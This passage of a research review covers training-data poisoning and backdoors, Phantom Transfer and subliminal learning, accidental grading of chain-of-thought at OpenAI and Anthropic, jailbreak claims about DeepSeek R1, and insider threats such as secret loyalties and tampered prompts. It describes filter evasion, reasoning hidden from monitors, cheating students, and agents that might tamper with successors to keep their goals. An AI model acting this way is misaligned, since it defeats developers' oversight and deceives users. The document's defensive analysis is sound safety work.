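That number makes the attack look harder than it is, because most of the failed attempts are on pages that have no comments. An attacker could skip those pages, and if every comment on the remaining ones went through, about 6,300 would be enough. But many sites block bots or moderate comments, and the experiment didn't include these defences. A frontier developer may also use different filters from those used for Dolma 3.

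The filters weren't designed to find poison. Pages with planted comments passed them only slightly less often (5.5%) than the same kind of page with its original comments (7.2%). Deduplication, which removes copies of documents, had no effect. It compared whole documents, so the same comment on two different pages would probably not count as a copy.

Rewriting the text worked better. Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rephrasing removed the signal from gibberish and from repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived.

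Opponents of AI are already trying to poison training data. Zhang and colleagues studied Poison Fountain, a service that lets website owners feed crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Three reviewers checked 322 of its documents and found errors in 68%. Yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters for StarCoder2, a public code model, close to the 95.0% for ordinary GitHub code.

These filters mostly check a document's form. Zhang and colleagues also tested the output of a "tarpit", a tool that traps crawlers by serving them endless meaningless pages. Only 16.4% of it passed the text filters at first, but 91.9% passed after the researchers added a full stop to the end of every paragraph.

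A small amount of this material has reached public datasets. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that serve such output, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain. FineWeb contained a single tarpit page. The documents are unlikely to create a backdoor, because they don't repeatedly pair one trigger with one response. Enough of them might make a model less accurate.

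### The DeepSeek R1 case

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) makes the best-known claim that poisoned web text compromised a commercial model. It reports that DeepSeek's R1 dropped its safeguards after a prompt told it to research Pliny's work on "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself. The prompt worked without an internet connection. Pliny had published prompts on GitHub for getting past the safeguards of more than 25 models, and the post concludes that R1 must have trained on them.

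This is weak evidence of poisoning. The prompt openly asks the model to ignore its restrictions, which might work on a model that had never seen Pliny's collection. R1's safeguards were also poor in general. ITPro reports that R1 did badly in Cisco's security tests and that another company, Wallarm, also jailbroke it. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found weak safeguards in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well.

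Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator don't report trying the prompt with a different name, searching R1's training data or getting confirmation from DeepSeek. Pliny had a personal interest in the result. The post is the only source Banerjee and Aarne cite for the case.

In a similar incident, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics by having it search the web for text that Pliny had put there months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a Cato Networks researcher quoted in The Stack, would classify this as indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads the attacker's text during the conversation and doesn't need to have trained on it. This can't explain the R1 case if R1 really was offline.

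R1's weights are public, so anyone could test the claim by running the prompt many times offline, with Pliny's name and with an invented one. If the prompt worked only with the real name, R1 had probably learned about Pliny during training. That could have happened because a crawler collected a popular public page, without anyone trying to poison the model.

### Source records and data attribution

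DeepSeek could settle part of the question by searching its training data for Pliny's collection. The answer would be more useful with a source record, which lists each document's web address or supplier, its collection date and the filters it passed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using such records alongside filters that screen for poisoned data.

Graf and colleagues propose several ways to use information about sources. A developer could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. The drawback is that some of the most useful text on the web, such as answers to programming questions, comes from visitors.

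Records also make it easier to search for poison. Suppose 3.4% of the 500 million documents come from pages with comments, as in the Common Crawl sample, and all 250 poisoned documents are among them. Reviewers could then draw their sample of a million documents from 17 million instead of 500 million. It would include about 15 poisoned documents on average. Even if reviewers recognised only one in five, they would have about a 95% chance of spotting at least one. But if the poison came from somewhere else, they would find nothing.

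Data attribution tries to identify the training examples responsible for a given model behaviour. The most direct method is to retrain the model without a particular example and see whether the behaviour changes. This takes far too much compute for a large model, so practical methods estimate the effect of removing an example from the model's internal calculations.

This is more useful for investigating a known backdoor than for finding a new one, because the investigator has to start from an example of the bad behaviour. It may also work poorly when the poison is spread over many documents. If 249 documents plant a backdoor just as well as 250, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so a method that scores documents one at a time could give all 250 a low score.

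### Fine-tuning data and Phantom Transfer

Anyone can put text on the web, but poisoning fine-tuning data usually requires access to the company or one of its suppliers. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) consider insiders the most capable attackers because they can directly change datasets and rewards. Insiders' poison also enters late in training, so less clean training follows to weaken it.

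Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so random checks work better. If 250 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one. At a minute each, one person could read the sample in about 17 hours, but recognising a poisoned example is harder than sampling one.

Some of the same researchers made poisoned training data that was extremely hard to recognise. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave one model a hidden instruction to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. Software then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target or praise it. A second model trained on the remaining, harmless-looking answers often named the target when asked for its favourite country or leader.

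None of the 11 defences the researchers tried on the data reliably stopped this attack. In one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and which target it favoured, but the model flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Simpler filters mistakenly flagged about as much of a clean dataset. Yet the filters caught every example of an ordinary backdoor with an odd trigger word.

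The researchers also had another model rewrite every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the poisoned data. For the comparison in the first column, they removed a random 10% of the answers.

| Target | After random removal | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% |

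Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the United Kingdom target but not for the Stalin target. Rewriting clearly helps against some targets, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which ones.

The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. All the answers in the main experiments were poisoned, and in further tests the result depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. The method is therefore a poor choice for someone who can plant only a few hundred web pages, but a supplier of a whole fine-tuning dataset could use it. The planted behaviour was also only a preference, much milder than the harmful encouragement in the secret-loyalty study.

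Training data can also teach a model behaviour that none of the examples show. Draganov and colleagues cite research by Betley and colleagues on "inductive backdoors", in which a model trained on facts about Hitler took on his persona. Souly and colleagues cite a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to give a particular response to a prompt when neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. A filter that looks for examples of the bad behaviour would miss such data, but may do better if it is told what else to look for. When Draganov and colleagues told a language model how the Hitler attack worked, it found every poisoned example.

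Questioning a trained model can reveal problems hidden in its training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, another model flagged a problem in 100% of direct-questioning tests on a model with a preference for Reagan that needed no trigger, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

A source record could help detect Phantom Transfer even though the answers look harmless. If the record includes the full instructions given to the model that wrote the answers, anyone who reads it will see that the model was told to favour Reagan. An outside supplier could leave that instruction out of the record, so the developer would have to generate the data itself or have the supplier generate it on a platform that logs every prompt automatically.

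## Trust in earlier models and past training runs

In the Phantom Transfer experiments, one model passed a preference to another through text that looked harmless. Frontier developers regularly use earlier models to build new ones, so a fault in one model could affect its successors long after that model is retired. To trace such a fault, a developer needs records of its earlier models as well as of its data and code.

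### Four routes from old models to new ones

A reused checkpoint is the most direct route, because fine-tuning starts from its weights and any backdoor in them is there from the beginning. The record should include the starting checkpoint's digest and a link to that checkpoint's own record, which should do the same for the checkpoint before it, back to random weights. Current records cover this route best. AI bills of materials list earlier models, and Atlas links each stage's attestation to the ones before it. But the chain of records often breaks when a checkpoint comes from another company. For example, NVIDIA's signature on its copy of Llama 3.1 does not cover any of Meta's work on the model.

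Older models also write training data for newer ones. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic data for GPT-5.5. Claude Mythos Preview, the model assessed in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), learned early in its training from transcripts of older Claude models. A useful record of such data would identify the exact model that wrote each document, the full prompt it received and the filters that the developer applied afterwards. A dataset's digest contains none of this. Naming the model in a public summary, as OpenAI does, is a start, but it doesn't let anyone trace a particular document.

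When an earlier model serves as the grader in reinforcement learning, the record should contain the grader's digest, its instructions and a list of everything it had access to when scoring. The training claims that Tan and colleagues propose for a promotion gate include scripts and settings, which might contain some of this information, but have no separate entry for the grader.

Finally, models write much of the code that trains their successors. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, a figure the company gave in June 2026. The share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic's doesn't measure how much of Claude's code is in the training pipeline, though it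 is probably more than a little.

People review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, which include the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly in model development. A Claude model also reviews changes; in April it was Opus 4.6. One earlier model may therefore be checking code that another wrote. The record of a code change should identify the model that wrote it, the instructions that model had, and the person or model that approved the change. A signed digest of a training script doesn't provide this information, because it is the same whoever wrote the script.

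### OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour, because a model that is about to cheat on a task often writes that it will.

This monitoring can stop working if graders read the reasoning too. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it will fake a test result, then fakes it, and the grader gives it a low score. Training on that score might make the model less likely to fake results, or only less likely to write about faking them. In the second case, the model would still cheat, but the monitor would find no sign of it in the reasoning.

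In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders in some of its reinforcement learning runs had seen the reasoning of models that it later released. Before publishing, the company showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which wrote an outside assessment titled *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, OpenAI found the fault by scanning past runs with software it had built to detect this kind of training automatically. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete attempts at a task.

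OpenAI ran several tests to find out whether the fault had done any damage. Graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't read it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. OpenAI also measured how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning, using a score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues). The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the fault hadn't affected the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

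In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning to see how much pressure would change it. The amounts it tried did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the fault was unlikely to have had substantial effects. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the fault raised about deploying these models. The remaining concern was about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking might have mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader might have marked down only those. The model could then have learned to stop mentioning it while its overall monitorability score stayed the same.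 The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the fault had suppressed power-seeking goals or other worrying things in the models' reasoning.

Frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny effect is hard to dismiss. OpenAI's comparison of graders couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed the score 1% of the time. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which gives

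1.5% × 1% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

for which the score could have depended on the reasoning. That may be more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure makes reasoning unreliable. OpenAI treats the real amount as a commercial secret.

The review also relies on OpenAI's honesty. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but some of its reassurances rest on evidence it didn't share. The reviewer said the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favourable results. Outsiders can check part of the work because OpenAI has published datasets and code for its monitorability tests. Some tests use private data, however. OpenAI has also added results from the full set to the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

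Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of old ones, so a tendency to leave things out of the reasoning could carry over to models that were not directly affected. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 partly on synthetic data from GPT-5.4, and the risk would be greatest if that data included reasoning.

### Anthropic's similar errors

A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a similar fault that affected a larger share of training. A technical error let reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had also screened some fine-tuning data from older models with filters that could read the reasoning.

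Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview. In one reassuring test, the company replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so the exact wording held no hidden information that helped it. In a second test, the model had to complete a secret side task without being caught. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The increase may have nothing to do with the error, because Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors.

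Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other incidents. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid exposing it. A separate technical error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed this error but missed the much larger one in the same model.

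The post also praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. Until OpenAI's later disclosure, even specialists who followed the subject closely were wrong about how those models were trained.

### A fault that valid records would miss

GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 all passed their release checks even though their developers were wrong about how the models had been trained. Signed records would probably have made no difference, because the developers misunderstood what their own code did, and a digest can't reveal that. The digests would have matched the training code that ran, and repeating a segment of training would have repeated the fault.

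Anyone who read the graders' input could have seen the problem. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples. The table shows the chance that at least one sample would contain reasoning the graders shouldn't see.

| Error | Share affected | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

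A 95% chance of finding the smallest error would take at least 30,000 samples, so the check should be automated. A program could change only the reasoning in a trajectory and test whether the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the 8% error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken about two weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, but the work would be worthwhile even if it took many times as long. A release gate could require the result of the automated test for every grader, signed together with the grader's digest.

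### Subliminal learning

Reading the training data may not reveal what a new model has inherited. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass on a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models.

1. *Create a teacher.* The researchers instruct a model to love cats, for example.
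2. *Generate numbers.* They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. *Filter the answers.* Software discards any answer that contains anything else.
4. *Train a student.* A fresh copy of the same model trains on 10,000 of these answers without seeing the instruction.
5. *Question the student.* The researchers ask about its favourite animal.

In one version, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4%.

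In the original experiments, transfer required the teacher and student to share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) recounts that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A simplified calculation helps explain this condition. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and the teacher acquires its preference through a small change Δ. On any input, the change alters the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output depends on each weight. If the student takes a training step of size η to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its weights move by about

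ηJᵀJΔ

The product of this movement with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so a small step moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it no further away, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply.

A shared start helps but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of experiments on small Pythia models, most with 160 million parameters. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did.

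| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

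In OLMo, another family of open models, the difference was smaller. The median increase was 9.6 points between copies of the same model and 2.5 points between models with different starting weights and data.

Subliminal learning can pass on behaviours and skills as well as preferences such as a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher tried to cheat in every game of computer chess. Its student did so in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. They also taught a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared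 with the teacher's 95.2%.

These results show that transfer can happen, but it often doesn't. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher to have a preference produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that the method failed for more complex ideas, such as AI being superior to humans. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, and concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of training only the small set. That conclusion is too strong, because Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights, although only in a very small model.

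Testers can still miss a fragile trait. One of the students that Nief and colleagues trained had a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt, so a tester who used only the default would have found nothing unusual.

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, the method that DeepSeek used to merge its specialists. Preferences still passed to the student, and with less training than when it learned from lists of numbers. Filtering the text can't reliably prevent this, because the student writes the text and is influenced only by the teacher's probabilities. Removing animal names from those probabilities greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it, and a developer could do this only if they knew about the preference. The record of a merged model should therefore include the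 digest and training history of every teacher.

### Is a successor like Thompson's compiler?

Thompson's altered compiler put a backdoor into each new version of itself, even though the source code was clean. A model can similarly inherit a trait that nobody could find by reading its training data and code.

Anthropic describes what may be a real example. Some of its older models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The company says it now generally avoids training models to make their reasoning look a particular way. But Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with this incentive. The incentive could therefore still have an effect after its removal, just as Thompson's compiler still used the number 11 after he deleted it from the source.

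The comparison is weaker for how well the trait survives. Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor perfectly, but training is noisy, and none of the students that Dubiński and colleagues trained matched its teacher. The chess student kept about half of the teacher's extra tendency to cheat. If every generation kept half, about 3% would remain after five. A frontier model also learns from many other sources, which could make the trait fade faster. But some traits could grow stronger. If graders miss a certain kind of cheating, each round of reinforcement learning will reward it again.

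To survive at full strength, a hidden trait would probably have to lead each model to plant it in the next, for instance by writing poisoned training data. Anthropic says this is possible in theory, but it has seen essentially no sign that Mythos Preview has such a motive. It is more concerned about ordinary inheritance, and says that training on a model's outputs is known to often pass on that model's tendencies.

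### The cost of an independent start

Wheeler's method exposes an altered compiler by building the same source with an unrelated compiler. The equivalent for a model would be to retrain it from different starting weights, without any data, graders or code from the company's earlier models.

This would cost as much as another full training run, and the result would probably be worse because it couldn't use the company's synthetic data. It also wouldn't be fully independent, because the web now contains a lot of text that models wrote, and the results from Tang and colleagues suggest that a little can pass even between unrelated models. If the training pipeline is like the rest of the company, Anthropic would also have to replace most of its code.

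Even then, the comparison would provide little evidence. Wheeler's two binaries should match bit for bit, but two untampered training runs with different starting weights produce completely different final weights and somewhat different answers. The developer would have to compare the models' behaviour, and a test would be no more likely to include a rare trigger than before.

Replacing one inherited component at a time is more practical. OpenAI did something like this when it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, and the comparison was informative because the company knew which fault it was looking for. A developer could also take its synthetic data from a different family of models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer is weaker between families because it relies partly on features specific to each model. But if those models belong to another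 company, the developer usually cannot check how they were trained.

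## Trust in people and AI agents with access to the pipeline

Someone who can change both a model and the evidence about it can make a tampered model look sound. AI companies publish little about who has what access, so the table shows typical roles, not the arrangements at any one company.

| Role | What they could change in the model | What they could change in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineers | Datasets and filters | Source records and dataset digests |
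| Researchers | Training code, settings and graders | Results of tests they run themselves |
| Infrastructure staff | Checkpoints, compilers and the served model | Logs and stored test results |
| Holders of signing keys | Nothing directly | Which files count as genuine |
| Evaluation staff | Usually nothing | Tests, scorers and reported results |
| Executives | Anything they can order others to change | Who reviews the results, and the final decision |
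| Contractors | The examples and ratings they supply | Source records for that material |
| AI agents | Whatever their credentials allow | Whatever their credentials allow |

Infrastructure staff are probably in the best position to tamper with a model alone. Suppose one administrator can write to both the checkpoint store and the server that holds test results and logs. They could edit the weights an hour before the company signs them, replace any test result that might reveal the edit, and delete the log entries for both changes. The release gate would then run as designed, but on false information.

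A researcher who trains a model and runs its evaluations could do much the same. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers handle data, training code and weights directly, and that their actions are less visible within the organisation than an executive's.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of an insider interfering with AI training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had fired an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a training project. The intern worked on the advertising technology team, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. According to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, ByteDance said that the intern had interfered with one of that team's research projects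 and that the company had informed the intern's university.

Rumours on Chinese social media put the damage at over $10 million, a figure that Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) repeated in its headline, but ByteDance denied the figure. Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training* reports that the company said its large language models and commercial operations were unaffected. Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project* reports that ByteDance also said a claim about 8,000 disrupted GPUs was inaccurate.

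Most of this comes from ByteDance's own statement, and the company had an obvious reason to play down the damage. Even by its account, an intern had enough access to disrupt a training project. The intern apparently sabotaged the training and didn't plant any behaviour in a released model, so the case is weak evidence about backdoors, which an insider would try to hide.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

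Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt that Grok used on X. Grok began telling users about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process for prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

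According to xAI, the May change affected a deployed configuration but not the weights, so checks on the weights or the training would not have detected it. But any tests run before 14 May were of a system that users no longer had. A developer therefore needs to sign the system prompt along with the weights, and have the servers reject any system prompt without a valid signature.

A prompt can also make a fault in the weights much worse. Banerjee and Aarne mention that a malicious system prompt could contain a backdoor's trigger. An insider could keep the trigger out of every release test and then activate the backdoor for all users by adding one line to the system prompt.

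xAI promised new checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on changes, as Newsday reported. That makes an odd instruction easier to notice, but it doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use. Two months later, members of the US Congress were still asking xAI which checks it had enacted, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

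### Executives who can override the controls

Most defences against insiders depend on the company wanting to catch them, which it may not if the insider runs the company. Banerjee and Aarne argue that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. They expect the temptation to do so to be greatest if a company's AI suddenly becomes far more capable, before the company has updated its rules.

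*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, also lists an executive at an AI company among those a secretly loyal model might serve. It distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, such as those stated in a published description of how the model should behave. Governments, customers and the public can object to an open loyalty because they know about it.

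A system that checks only for authorisation can miss an attack, because a CEO can authorise almost anything. If the CEO has engineers train a model to favour the CEO's interests and hides this from users and the board, the change may be fully authorised, but its secrecy still violates the model's integrity.

The release procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic don't remove this risk. OpenAI's board can overrule the CEO, for example, but it depends largely on evidence from people who work for the CEO.

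Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest, because its cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. These cases show that executives can defeat their own companies' controls, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, since Banerjee and Aarne chose them because they involved fraud. Other frauds may also have gone undiscovered.

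### Doubts about secret loyalties

An executive who can't write training code would need help. Suppose a plot requires k people besides the executive, and each independently has a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is

0.9ᵏ

The plotters' odds are 81% with two helpers, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. The true odds could be better, because people who work on separate pieces may not realise what they are building. AI agents could improve the odds further by doing the work of several engineers.

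It is also unclear how reliably anyone could plant such a loyalty. Even the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained didn't always activate when it should have, and their models were far smaller than today's frontier systems. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the broader kind, in which a model looks for its own opportunities to help someone. Later training might also weaken the loyalty. The attacker would probably want to test it, and a series of questions about how the model treats one executive would look suspicious in the logs.

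There is no confirmed case of a secret loyalty at a frontier laboratory. The position paper's nearest example is a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description matches July 2025 reports that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions, but xAI said it hadn't intended this, and users could see the searches.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because auditors have rarely found a model's loyalties when they didn't know whom it served. Banerjee and Aarne rate governments as the most likely to attempt an attack on integrity and insiders as moderately likely, though a government could also recruit an insider. These ratings are judgements that aren't based on quantitative data. The main safeguards are useful however likely insider attacks are, because they also protect against honest mistakes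 and outsiders with stolen passwords.

### Safeguards and their failure conditions

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve each model deployment and each change to a dataset or filter. Choosing the second person at random makes collusion harder. Suppose two of a company's 200 engineers are colluding. If the author of a change picks the reviewer, the pair can approve each other's work every time, but if software picks at random from the other 199 engineers, the chance of picking the accomplice is about 0.5% each time.

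Even an honest reviewer can miss a problem. If reviewers notice a well-disguised backdoor 20% of the time, an attacker has an 80% chance of getting it through. Requiring approval also doesn't protect against an administrator who can bypass the approval system, as someone evidently did at xAI.

The company should also separate training from evaluation. The evaluation team needs its own accounts, machines and key for signing results, and it should fetch the model by its digest instead of accepting a copy from the training team. Trainers then can't rewrite a bad score or swap in a cleaner model for the test. But the separation is only partial if one administrator runs both sets of machines, or if the evaluators rely on a grader that the training team built. It also offers little protection against an executive who manages both teams.

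Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access that their work requires. A person's permissions can understate what they are able to change, because people can act through software. A researcher without write access to the checkpoint store can still alter a checkpoint by changing the code of a training job that has write access. The company therefore has to count everyone who can edit that code as able to change the weights.

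Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge as well as access. Different teams could build different data filters, so that no ordinary insider would know how to get poisoned data past all of them. They admit that this lowers productivity, could make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. They also propose planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them, which would help expose an insider who had secretly weakened a filter.

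Logs deter insiders only if insiders can't rewrite them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. The company should give control of that storage to people who don't administer the training machines. Even a complete, unaltered log can mislead, because it usually records which account did something, so an attacker who uses a colleague's password appears in the log as that colleague. Logs also don't help if an administrator can turn off recording first, or if nobody reads them.

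Signing keys can be split so that no individual can approve a model alone. To divide a key k among five people so that any three can use it, software chooses random numbers a and b and calculates

f(x) = k + ax + bx²

using arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number. The five people receive f(1) to f(5). Any three of these values determine the curve, and therefore f(0), which is the key. Two values are compatible with every possible key, so two people learn nothing. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of at least three corrupt holders would be about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single holder.

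The people who hold shares of the signing key may not be independent, especially if they all report to the same executive. They could also sign a bad model in good faith, because they see only its digest. A machine that reassembles the key could be used to steal it, so the company should use a method that lets the holders sign jointly without reassembling the key.

Screening meant to keep dangerous people out will mostly flag innocent people, because dangerous people are rare. Suppose 2 of a company's 2,000 employees are malicious, and screening catches 80% of malicious people while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag about 100 innocent employees and one or two malicious ones. Screening is more useful for deciding who should hold the most sensitive access than for proving that someone is trustworthy. It also misses people who turn against the company after being hired.

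### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, sets out the best-known security standard for AI companies. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels, from SL1 to SL5. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, SL1 protects against amateurs and SL3 against crime syndicates or insiders. SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state-backed hackers, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable governments. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

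RAND wrote these levels to prevent theft and explicitly excluded model integrity from their scope. Some of the measures also protect against tampering, but others barely help.

| RAND measure | Level | Against theft | Against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | SL4 | Slow down copying | Little help |
| Monitoring logs protected by hardware | SL4 | Show who read the weights | Show who changed them, if they record changes |
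| SLSA Level 3 for all software | SL4 | Helps keep out software that steals | Also makes false build records harder to create |
| Insider threat programme and integrity tests for staff | SL4 | Help | Help |
| Supervised access for everyone | SL5 | Makes copying risky | Helps if the supervisor understands the change |
| Completely isolated network for weights not in production | SL5 | Closes most routes out | Doesn't stop poison in approved data |

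A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights but doesn't stop someone from tampering with them. Stealing a 3.2-terabyte copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights through a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take about 37 days. Someone who wants to edit ten neurons doesn't need to send any weights out, and the new values would probably fit in under a megabyte.

Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting authorised access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND's compromise is to let most staff use the weights through restricted interfaces that make copying difficult. This works well against theft, but an interface that allows fine-tuning lets people change a model without reading its weights. For integrity, the company also has to count the people who can alter the data, the graders or the training code.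 RAND left training data out partly because so much of it comes from public sources or outside suppliers, which also makes it easy to poison.

Later proposals only partly fill this gap. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on the RAND report, proposes a national programme to protect AI from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. Personnel security is one of the programme's five areas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the levels to techniques and design knowledge, but still focuses on unauthorised disclosure.

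### AI agents as insiders

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) treats AI agents as a new kind of insider because companies give them permissions like an employee's. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, Claude was writing over 90% of the code the company merged.

Agents can cause harm without a human attacker. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a model with goals its developer didn't intend might tamper with its successor's training to preserve those goals, though they thought models at the time probably weren't capable of this. An agent can also follow instructions from a dishonest employee, or from an outsider whose text it reads while working.

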